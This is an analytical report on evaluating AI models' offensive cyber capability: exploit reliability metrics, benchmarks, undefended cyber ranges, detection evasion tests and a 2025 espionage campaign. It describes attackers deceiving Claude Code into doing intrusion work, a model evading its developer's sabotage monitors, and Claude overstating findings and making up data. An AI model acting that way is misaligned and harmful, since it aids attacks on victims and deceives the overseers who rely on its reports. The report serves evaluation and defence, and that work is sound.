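When Jang and colleagues repeated their kernel tests, GPT-5.4 completed different tasks from one run to the next. That variation comes from the model. Once an exploit is finished, its results can also vary. An image file might take over the viewer one time in five and crash it the other four. People call both reliability, and they are easy to confuse because both are success rates.

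An attempt is one try at building an exploit, and a launch is one use of the finished exploit. Suppose model A produces an exploit in only 1 attempt out of 50, but the exploit works in 99% of launches. Model B produces an exploit in every attempt, but its exploits work in only half of launches. A benchmark that averages over attempts would rank B far above A. An attacker with one chance at a well-defended company might still prefer A, because failed attempts cost money but happen on the attacker's own machines, where nobody else sees them. Failed launches happen on the victim's machines, where they may be noticed.

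### When a launch fails

*Pspray*, a paper on Linux kernel security, explains that attackers try to raise their success rates because a failed attempt can expose the attacker. It puts the average success rate at 56.1% for exploits of one common type of kernel memory flaw.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Playing for K(H)eaps*, got a similar figure by repeatedly launching 17 human-written kernel exploits in virtual machines. According to the study's *Artifact Appendix*, the exploits worked 54.3% of the time on average, and a combination of stabilising measures raised that to 91.2%. An attacker who had to take over ten machines without a failed launch would have about a 0.2% chance of success at the lower rate and 40% at the higher one. Even specialists have trouble judging stability, since many of the kernel experts Zeng and colleagues interviewed were wrong about which measures help.

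An unreliable exploit is still useful to some attackers. Someone who uses a one-in-five exploit against 10,000 unpatched routers can expect to control 2,000 of them, and may not care about the rest. An unreliable exploit therefore deserves some credit in a test, but ExploitGym gives it full credit, because Wang and colleagues allow repeated launches. The one-in-five exploit has an 89% chance of capturing the secret within ten launches.

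Google has held human researchers to a higher standard of reliability. Its kernelCTF programme, which supplied some of ExploitGym's flaws, pays researchers for Linux kernel exploits. Under one version of the rules, Google offered a base reward of $21,337, plus $10,000 if the exploit worked in at least 90% of runs. For a target with an experimental protection that relies partly on chance, it rejected exploits that worked less than 70% of the time.

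Testers could apply the same check to exploits that models write. It would need no further use of the model, but it could take a lot of computing time. One configuration of the experiment by Zeng and colleagues took 1,680 processor-days.

### One attempt, any of three, all three

Let *p* be the probability that a model produces a working exploit for a particular flaw in one attempt. If attempts are independent and *p* is the same for each, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. The probability that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*ᵏ, or pass^k. As *k* increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

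Lee and Brumley gave Claude Mythos Preview three attempts at each flaw in *ExploitBench*. It achieved arbitrary code execution at least once on 18 flaws, and the median for those flaws was two successes in three. If *p* is 2/3, the three measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 2/3 | 67% |
| Success at least once in three | 1 − (1/3)³ = 26/27 | 96% |
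| Success in all three | (2/3)³ = 8/27 | 30% |

So a report could describe the same ability as 96% or 30% without making an arithmetic mistake.

These figures are imprecise, since two successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). Papers also estimate pass^k in different ways. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the observed success rate to the power *k*, which gives the 30% in the table. *WRIT* (2026) calculates the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Three attempts form only one group of three, and here it contains a failure, so the method gives 0%. It is informative only when testers make more than *k* attempts.

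The median of two in three also leaves out the 23 flaws on which Mythos Preview failed every time. Lee and Brumley report that the model succeeded in all three attempts on at least one flaw. Given that and the median, between 29 and 44 of its 123 attempts must have succeeded, or 24–36%. The headline result is higher, at 18 of 41 flaws (44%), because it counts the best of three attempts on each flaw.

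#### Why averages mislead

The formulas work for one flaw at a time, but they can be badly wrong if *p* is an average over many flaws. Suppose a model always exploits two flaws and never exploits a third. Its average success rate is 67%. The share of flaws it exploits at least once in three attempts is also 67%, as is the share it exploits in all three attempts, because more attempts don't change the result for any of the flaws.

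Current models show this pattern on other kinds of work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts, and its estimated chance of completing a given task 20 times in a row was 46.9%. That chance would have been about 0.002% if Astra had been equally likely to succeed on every task, so it must have been almost perfectly dependable on a large share of the tasks and poor on many of the others. Kimi K3 was much less consistent. It completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts was only 17.6%.

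The choice of measure matters in security tests too. Xiao and colleagues gave models the patches for 18 Firefox flaws and asked for a proof of concept for each. With three attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on 14 flaws and Claude Opus 4.8 on 11, so they looked fairly close. When the researchers gave each model 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on only one. Fifty attempts give much better evidence of consistency than three, but the researchers ran them only for proofs of concept. For full exploits, they allowed three attempts per flaw and counted the flaw as exploited if any attempt succeeded.

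### ExploitBench's three rounds

*ExploitBench* tests each submission in three randomised rounds and credits a capability above the level of a crash only if it works in all three. These rounds catch copied addresses and also test how reliable an exploit is. A submission that works in half its launches has a 12.5% chance of passing, while one that works in 90% has a 73% chance. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that this denies credit to some flaky exploits, which they intended.

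Repeated submissions weaken the rule, because the model can submit as often as its turns allow and keeps any credit it earns. If it submitted the half-reliable exploit ten times, it would have a 74% chance of passing at least once. A stricter test would launch the final exploit many more times after the model had finished.

All three rounds also use the same build of V8 in the same test environment. Lee and Brumley say they do not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure of the version, or when the target's memory is in a different state. The rounds also don't show how reliably an exploit works on a busy computer. Zeng and colleagues found that heavy workloads made kernel exploits less reliable, though more than half of those using one stabilising technique still worked over 90% of the time. Browser exploits may respond differently to heavy workloads.

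Xiao and colleagues also rebuilt each Windows exploit and ran it on a fresh virtual machine that the model had never touched. This rules out exploits that work only because of something left over from their development. But the fresh machine ran the same version of Windows, and a successful repeat doesn't show how often an exploit works.

#### A nearly deterministic exploit

Some evidence suggests that a model can write more stable exploits than humans have. Public exploits for CVE-2023-6702, a flaw in V8, depended on chance. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's exploit for the same flaw was nearly deterministic, meaning it worked almost every time. Lee and another expert had dismissed the plan for this exploit as too complex.

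Bugcrowd calls the approach "deterministic" rather than "nearly deterministic", and neither account gives a success rate. The benchmark score could not have shown how reliable the exploit is, because exploits that work 90% and 99.9% of the time can both pass three rounds. The finding came from experts who studied the exploit itself. They chose it because it was impressive, so it is good evidence that Mythos Preview can write a very stable exploit but weak evidence that it usually does.

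### Which figure to use

Published results combine attempts and launches in different ways:

| Test | Attempts behind each result | What the exploit has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | One | Work once, with repeated launches allowed |
| ExploitBench, May paper | Best of three | Work in three rounds in a row |
| ExploitBench, public leaderboard | Average over attempts | Work in three rounds in a row |
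| Anthropic's Firefox test | Best of three | Work on the unpatched version and fail on the patched one |
| Anthropic's Windows test | Best of three | Work again on a fresh machine |
| kernelCTF, for human entrants | Not applicable | Work in 90% of runs to earn the bonus |

Epoch AI uses the leaderboard's average, so its *ExploitBench* figures are not comparable with the paper's counts. Scoring is even more lenient on SCONE-bench, the smart-contract test, where Cheng and colleagues report the best of eight attempts.

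Developers' announcements also differ in how they count attempts. OpenAI's perfect *ExploitBench* score for GPT-6 Astra combines five attempts at each flaw. A model that succeeded in 56% of its attempts at each flaw would have an even chance of getting the same score. Anthropic gave a per-attempt rate when it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had a "near-0% success rate at autonomous exploit development".

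An exploit can be affordable even when the success rate is near zero, and an attacker who needs only one may care more about the total price than about how many attempts fail. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits cost about $2,000 each, including all the failed attempts. Xiao and colleagues give about the same average cost for Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits, which were a much greater achievement because the Firefox exploits worked only with important protections removed.

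The best measure of whether a model could give an attacker a working exploit at all is therefore whether it succeeds at least once in many attempts, reported with the total cost. Three failures are poor evidence that a model can't produce one. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all three attempts 73% of the time, and testers would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success.

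The success rate per attempt is better for questions about volume, such as how many of a month's patches an attacker could turn into exploits on a fixed budget. Success in every attempt matters most when nobody is there to check the work or start again, as in an automated attack where one failed step can end the campaign.

None of these figures gives the chance that an exploit will work the first time against a real target. To estimate that chance, testers need to launch the finished exploit many times on fresh machines, including busy ones and ones with slightly different software. If a model builds an exploit in 67% of attempts and its exploits work in 54% of launches, an attacker with time for only one attempt and one launch has a 36% chance of success.

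An attacker with more time can do better by asking a model for several exploits, testing them on a private copy of the target and keeping the most stable one. The extra attempts can make up for unreliable launches if the copy closely matches the victim's machine.

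## Measuring whether a model can avoid detection

A reliable exploit leaves fewer failed attempts for defenders to notice, but it does not hide what the attacker does next. Detection evasion is the ability to reach a goal without being detected by the people or tools that monitor a network.

Few public tests measure whether a model can avoid detection. In the main series of results, from Irregular, evasion scores have stayed just above 50% while scores for vulnerability research and exploitation have risen to 100%. The gap is probably real on Irregular's tasks, but there are so few tasks that the gap is weak evidence about evasion in general.

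### What counts as evasion

Detection evasion is easy to confuse with several other abilities:

- *Defeating a software protection.* Memory randomisation makes an exploit fail, whereas monitoring reports that something has happened. An exploit can get past every protection on a computer and still set off an alarm.
- *Getting past a model's safeguards.* Here the obstacle belongs to the model's developer rather than the victim. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Those monitors watch the model itself, so the finding is weak evidence about hiding from a victim's security team.
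- *Keeping access after a restart.* An intruder can hold on to a computer through many restarts while setting off alarms every day. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark on real systems, already includes surviving a reboot as a goal, but mentions avoiding alerts only as a possible addition.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It has split the catalogue's "Defense Evasion" category into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026). D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that stealth means hiding malicious activity within legitimate behaviour, while impairment means disabling or weakening security controls. A model can avoid raising alerts either way, so testers need a separate record, which the model cannot alter, to tell which one it did.

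### Four levels of defence

What a test can show about evasion depends on who or what is watching:

| Level of defence | What a success proves | What testers can count |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | The model can carry out the technical steps | Goals reached, time, cost |
| Alerts recorded but not acted on | The same, and the log shows whether the tools would have noticed | Alerts raised, time to the first alert, goals reached before it |
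| Automated response | The model can avoid or recover from software that blocks it | Blocks, recoveries, goals reached despite them |
| Human or AI defenders who react | The model can beat these defenders on this network | Time to detection, time to removal, goals reached before removal |

UK AISI's ranges are at the bottom level. When Claude Mythos Preview completed one, UK AISI noted that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and that the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger alerts. A later UK AISI report on open-weight models listed the same gaps.

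Recording alerts would be an easy improvement, because the attack task could stay the same. Suppose two models each reach a company's payroll server in three hours. One triggers 40 alerts, starting five minutes in, and the other triggers none. An evaluation that doesn't record alerts would give them the same score, even though only the second has shown any sign of stealth.

An alert count is still hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on the security tools and their settings. Its meaning also depends on whether the network has ordinary users, whose activity sets off false alarms that a real security team has to separate from the attacker's alerts. If nobody tells the model to try to go undetected, the count measures its default behavior rather than its ability to avoid detection.

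Even when defenders can react, a model may succeed without evading detection if it finishes before they remove it. If defenders notice an intruder after 20 minutes and need two more hours to remove it, a model that can finish in 90 minutes doesn't need stealth. Testers should therefore report the time to detection separately from whether the model succeeded.

#### A range with some defences

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes eight simulated company networks, four of which test whether a model can evade defences. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are decoy services meant to attract intruders. In selected networks, an AI agent defends the network by reacting to suspicious activity.

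GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks on these networks. Some agents quickly regained access after antivirus software removed their files, which shows resilience rather than stealth, because the software had already detected them. The agents also repeatedly set off honeypots and triggered warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that stealth remains an open challenge for current agents.

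However, the score counts the machines an agent takes over and doesn't deduct points for alerts. The published example instructions tell the agent to "iterate aggressively" and compromise as many machines as it can, and don't mention staying unnoticed. So the noise shows how agents behave when asked for speed and breadth, and they might be quieter if told to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues also don't publish alert counts or times to detection, which would have made the networks much more useful for measuring evasion.

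### Irregular's flat scores

The evasion tasks in Irregular's suite of short tasks test whether a model can avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools. The table combines figures from Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Model | Report | Evasion | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Network attack |
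|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | 53% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 91% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 85% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 100% | 100% |

The one-point difference between Sol and Astra means very little, because Sol's evasion score is five points lower in the later report than in the earlier one, and Irregular does not explain why.

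The whole suite has only 22 tasks across the three categories. Irregular does not publish how many test evasion, but its other figures imply a minimum. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once and averaged 100% in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must be evasion tasks. If all evasion tasks count equally, there must be at least five, because with four, two complete failures would limit the average to 50%. An even split across the categories would give about seven.

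With seven tasks and, say, ten attempts at each, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 17 percentage points between two equally able models, so a real improvement of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

The flat average may also hide changes on individual tasks. In Irregular's earlier report, GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 tasks at least once. If the tasks were the same, Astra never solved two evasion tasks that both older models had sometimes solved, and it must have done better on others for the average to stay flat. Refusals are one possible explanation for the two unsolved tasks. Irregular tested Sol without the cyber safeguards used in deployment, but did not report whether it tested Astra the same way.

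The longer series is better evidence than the comparison between Sol and Astra. Five evasion scores for four models all fall between 51% and 56%, while exploitation scores rose from 72% to 100%. This pattern is unlikely to be only chance, even though the set-up may have changed between reports. Progress in exploitation has probably brought little progress on Irregular's evasion tasks. But testing more models on the same few tasks does not show how they would do on other tasks or against human defenders.

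Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes the model's abilities as less transferable to real operations "where avoiding detection is critical", but gives no evasion score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists operational security (an attacker's care to avoid exposure) as a limit and reports that GPT-5.5 solved every short task. The 54% average for evasion appeared only in the later report on Sol.

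The average is the more useful of those two figures, because a single failure at evasion may end the attack.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

The most direct public test of stealth against active defenders is *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each of two simulated networks ten times. One network represented a technology company and the other a pair of organisations in a military exercise. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half the runs and alias2-mini, a much smaller model, in the other half.

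All ten runs on the company network ended in compromise, and none of the ten on the military network did. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout determined the outcome, regardless of which model was defending.

Two runs make the split less clean than it looks. Their definition of a compromise requires the attacker to gain top-level control of the network or take over at least three machines by moving through it. In one company run, the attacker took over two machines before the defender contained it, yet the run counts as a compromise. In one military run, the attacker also took over two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and the run counts as a successful defence.

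The number of machines attackers took shows that the choice of defender also mattered more than the win-or-lose result suggests. On the company network, attackers took an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did, though each average comes from only five runs.

The study also cannot separate the effect of layout from the other differences between the two networks. The company network had ready-made weaknesses and was already known to be easier. In earlier work, an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 4 hours to take over the whole company network and about 48 hours for the military one. Five and a half hours would therefore probably have been too short to take over the whole military network even without defenders, though it might have been enough to take part of it.

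Running the same attack with and without defenders is a better way to measure what they contribute. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) did this on several networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Balassone and colleagues report that adding AI defenders in that study cut attackers' success rates by between 0% and 55%.

#### How well did the attackers hide?

Balassone and colleagues measured stealth as the time between the attacker's first observable action and the defender's first sign of noticing. This time ranged from 8 minutes to more than 2 hours, and in three runs the defender never noticed the attacker.

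These times alone are a poor measure of the attacker's skill. In one undetected run, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses and still failed to take over a single machine, so it escaped notice because the defender was poor at detection, not because it was stealthy. In another undetected run, the attacker took over the whole company network in 84 minutes. In a third run, the defender noticed the attacker within 21 minutes but still lost four machines. Reporting only detection or only the outcome would misdescribe at least one of these runs.

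The researchers saw none of the traditional concealment techniques, even though they had told the model to imitate hacking groups known for some of them. However, they argue that attackers in eight of the company runs achieved an unplanned form of stealth. Anyone designing a test of evasion would have to decide in advance whether unplanned stealth counts.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini and the attackers' scaffold. An AI model drafted the report on each run from the logs, and a person then checked it. Both facts are reasons for another group to repeat the study, preferably with human defenders, though neither invalidates the results.

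### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes its exploit tests at length but covers evasion in only part of one sentence, which repeats Irregular's 52% without a comparison. None of the public or internal benchmarks that OpenAI ran itself scores evasion. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under a definition that does not mention avoiding detection. UK AISI's ranges also have no penalties for triggering alerts, so outsiders have very little evidence about how well Astra can avoid detection.

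Evaluators have good reasons to keep their tasks secret. A detailed account of a successful evasion would show attackers what a common security tool misses, and the tool's users might have no quick fix. Published tasks could also end up in the training data of later models. Liu and colleagues nevertheless released their whole benchmark, including the defended networks, so others could reproduce the results.

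Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch, and it can let the developer control what outsiders report. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this requirement, which does not mean that OpenAI changed any findings, but readers cannot check whether the review removed anything.

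Much of the missing information could be published at little risk. An attacker would gain very little from knowing the number of evasion tasks and attempts, the success rate on each unnamed task, the level of defence, whether a single alert meant failure, or whether testers told the model to avoid detection. With those details, readers could judge how much a score of 52% shows about a model's ability to avoid detection.

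Trusted reviewers could examine the rest in private. OpenAI already does something similar in biology. It doesn't publish its detailed threat scenarios, but it has shared them with selected third parties for feedback and validation.

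## Measuring whole attacks on simulated networks

An exploit test ends when the model gains control of one program, while a cyber range tests whether the model can go on to reach a goal several machines away. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had solved UK AISI's hardest range in every run they completed. Both started with access to the internal network, and nobody tried to stop them. The result is therefore strong evidence that they can carry out a long attack, but weak evidence that they could break in from outside or avoid detection.

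### What a range adds to an exploit test

In ExploitGym, the model gets a flaw and a target, while in a range it gets a network and a goal, such as copying the payroll records from a server three machines away. In the range, the model has to plan the attack on its own, including which machine to try first.

Each step depends on earlier ones, so if a model misses a password on the first machine, the tester can't learn whether it could have handled the payroll server. If the password is old, the model has to detect this and find another way. At the end, the tester can check whether the model has the payroll records without relying on its own report.

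### Step success and campaign success

Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the model finishes only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. The result is very different if the model can recover:

| After a failed step | Success per step | Chance of finishing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ends | 95% | 36% |
| Half of failures allow one more try | 97.4% | 59% |
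| Every failure allows one more try | 99.75% | 95% |

Raising the success rate to 99% per step without any recovery would give an overall success rate of 82%, so in this example a second try helps more than a large gain in skill.

The table assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first, which is often too optimistic. A model that has misunderstood the network may repeat its mistake, and some failures are permanent, such as crashing the only machine that leads to the target. Retries also use up the budget, and on a monitored network each one may set off another alert.

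Success on self-contained tasks can therefore be a poor guide to success on a whole network. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with 2.5 million tokens per task, always completed the six longest tasks in the institute's set of self-contained challenges. Each would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. On a range that would take a human about 20 hours, the model finished six of ten attempts, even with a token budget 40 times as large.

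The same report uses the self-contained tasks to measure the pace of progress, because two ranges were too few to establish a trend. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. None of those tasks requires working through a whole network, so the trend is only a rough guide to progress on whole attacks.

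### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In The Last Ones, the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database on a simulated company network. The designers built in a 32-step route that includes exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software operates. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring method that groups the steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one reached. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

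UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. A full run is 32 steps, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

As on *ExploitBench*, a pass/fail score would hide partial progress. The average number of steps completed shows that progress, but it can overstate how useful a model is to an attacker. Opus 4.6 averages almost three-quarters as many steps as Mythos Preview, but an attacker who wants the database gets nothing from a run that stops halfway unless a person can do the rest.

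Steps are not a standard unit of difficulty either. Cooling Tower, the institute's other early range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, yet Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the April tests. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is not evidence that it would be bad at attacking industrial equipment. In any range where later steps depend on earlier ones, an early obstacle can keep testers from measuring the skills needed later. Testers could measure those skills by starting some runs beyond the obstacle.

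UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. But the newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, so it probably was more capable.

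All these figures are low estimates, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. However, both ranges are undefended and begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks where it already had access, which seems right.

### Zero Energy

Unlike a range with a planted route, a real network isn't guaranteed to have a way through. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no planted route. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute took five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps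 helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

Leaving out the route has drawbacks. There is no planned list of steps to score, and nobody knows in advance whether the range can be solved. If every model had failed, the range might simply have been impossible. That turned out not to be a problem:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
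| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The figures in headlines came mostly from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of the median. Some coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with making one, and does not show how long human attackers would take.

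Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, which would still be high for a long attack. A model that could not recover from failed steps would need to succeed at 98.5% of steps to finish a 20-step attack 74% of the time. Recovery is a more likely explanation for the success rate. UK AISI found that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. Experiments often fail, so a model that works this way and still finishes every run must be good at recovering from failure.

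#### What the caveats rule out

UK AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show the models' underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that it later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards.

A configuration error is more of a problem because it gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models still had no login credentials, but UK AISI describes their position as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about breaking in from outside, and some of the network's defences may have gone untested. The error matters less for comparisons with The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which start inside the network on purpose. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test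 attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

The range had automated security controls, but no team that monitored the network and responded. This is probably the most important limitation, because the attacks were slow. A security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice and remove the intruder at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, and almost two days at GPT-6 Astra's.

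The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. (UK AISI had a separate incident during range tests in August 2026.)

Even with these caveats, the result is a major advance. Once inside a small network built to good security standards, with no one responding to the attack, both Astra models can find an unplanned route and reach the goal without human help. They do so consistently and for a few hundred dollars. The foothold probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since the error seems to have affected its runs too. UK AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model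 can qualify for that rating if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal.

### CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's own ranges

A model that does well on one range may not do as well on others. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios that test planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but averaged 59% on these scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten, including one no OpenAI model had solved before. If the scenarios count equally, it averaged about 66% on those nine.

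On Irregular's short network attack tasks, Sol scored 94% and Astra 100%. A chain of 21 steps at 94% each would succeed about 27% of the time, so compounding alone could explain Sol's drop on the scenarios. This comparison is rough because the scenarios are not just short tasks joined together. But Astra had no failures on the short tasks to compound, so its failures on the scenarios must come from something those tasks do not capture, such as harder steps or the need to choose between plans.

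OpenAI also runs its own ranges. The one it used for GPT-5.3-Codex, like UK AISI's, had no defenders, so good results on both would not show how a model would perform against active defenders.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Ranges also leave out the people who might help a model attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

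Claude did 80–90% of the work in a cyberattack independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers had falsely presented the work to Claude as defensive testing for a security company. technology24foryou's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign.

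Claude also did not have to manage the whole attack. An article of the same title on Briefly quotes Anthropic's explanation that the attackers' software divided the operation into small technical tasks. Claude carried these out on the human operators' instructions, while the software tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. In a range, the model has to do much more of this management itself.

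The 80–90% figure is therefore closer to a step score than a campaign score. If people had to handle 5 steps of a 32-step attack, the model would do 84% of the steps but would not complete the attack alone. That fits the range results, in which no model finished The Last Ones until the following April.

Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. A model cannot pass a range by inventing the stolen data, but in a real campaign a person has to catch the error, or the next steps may be based on a false result.

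#### What critics disputed

Anthropic's report met a lot of scepticism. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, writes that many people in the security industry thought the AI's actual role was unclear. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some independent researchers doubted that agents of the time could do what the company described. It also notes that only a few of the dozens of attacks succeeded.

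The low success rate is a weak objection, because a model can do most of the work in an attack that fails. Models have completed whole simulated attacks with no human help, so the doubts about agents' abilities now look much weaker. But what models could do in 2026 does not confirm what Claude did in September 2025.

The lack of public evidence is a better objection. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had not published a single indicator of compromise, a technical trace that other organisations could look for on their own networks. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's Klein could not share all the evidence that pointed to China.

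Attribution has little bearing on the model's ability. The 80–90% figure is relevant, but its meaning depends on what counts as work. If Claude ran a thousand routine scans while a person made five hard decisions, Claude would have done over 99% of the actions but perhaps much less than half of the difficult work. Anthropic's account is good evidence that attackers used a model for much of a real operation, but the percentage is too vague to compare with a range score.

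### Does a campaign need new exploits?

Many attackers can get what they want without a new exploit, because networks often have insecure settings, exposed passwords and accounts with too many permissions. Human teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, relied on weaknesses like these in tests at critical infrastructure organisations and identified no zero-days, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*.

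AI models have often done the same. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

Real attackers seem to be following the same pattern. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency also said that the agents' tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, but that attacks had become faster, cheaper, more persistent and easier to run in large numbers.

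An attack can be original even if each of its steps is familiar. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a real computing system could reach other users' data. UK AISI says finding the route cost less than £150 in tokens and that routine checks would probably have missed it. The route depended on a configuration mistake, so the difficult part was seeing how the steps fitted together.

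This evidence probably understates how often attackers use new exploits, because victims are less likely to notice an attack through an unknown flaw. New exploits also matter more against well-defended targets, and OpenAI's models used several in the Hugging Face attack. Zero Energy also required original research, though that could mean combining known weaknesses in a new way rather than finding a new software flaw.

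A low exploit-development score is weak evidence that a model cannot run a campaign, as Kimi K3's one success on a simulated company network showed. This matters because the NCSC attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

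## Tests on real systems with no planted flaw

UK AISI built the Zero Energy network itself, though without a planned route. Some testers go further and give the model a phone, database or browser that people already use, without knowing whether it has a usable flaw. The model has to find a flaw and exploit it in the same run, so these tests measure together the two abilities that *ExploitBench* and ExploitGym separate. The most ambitious is FrontierCyber, which Irregular published in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 of its 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

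### Why put the two abilities back together?

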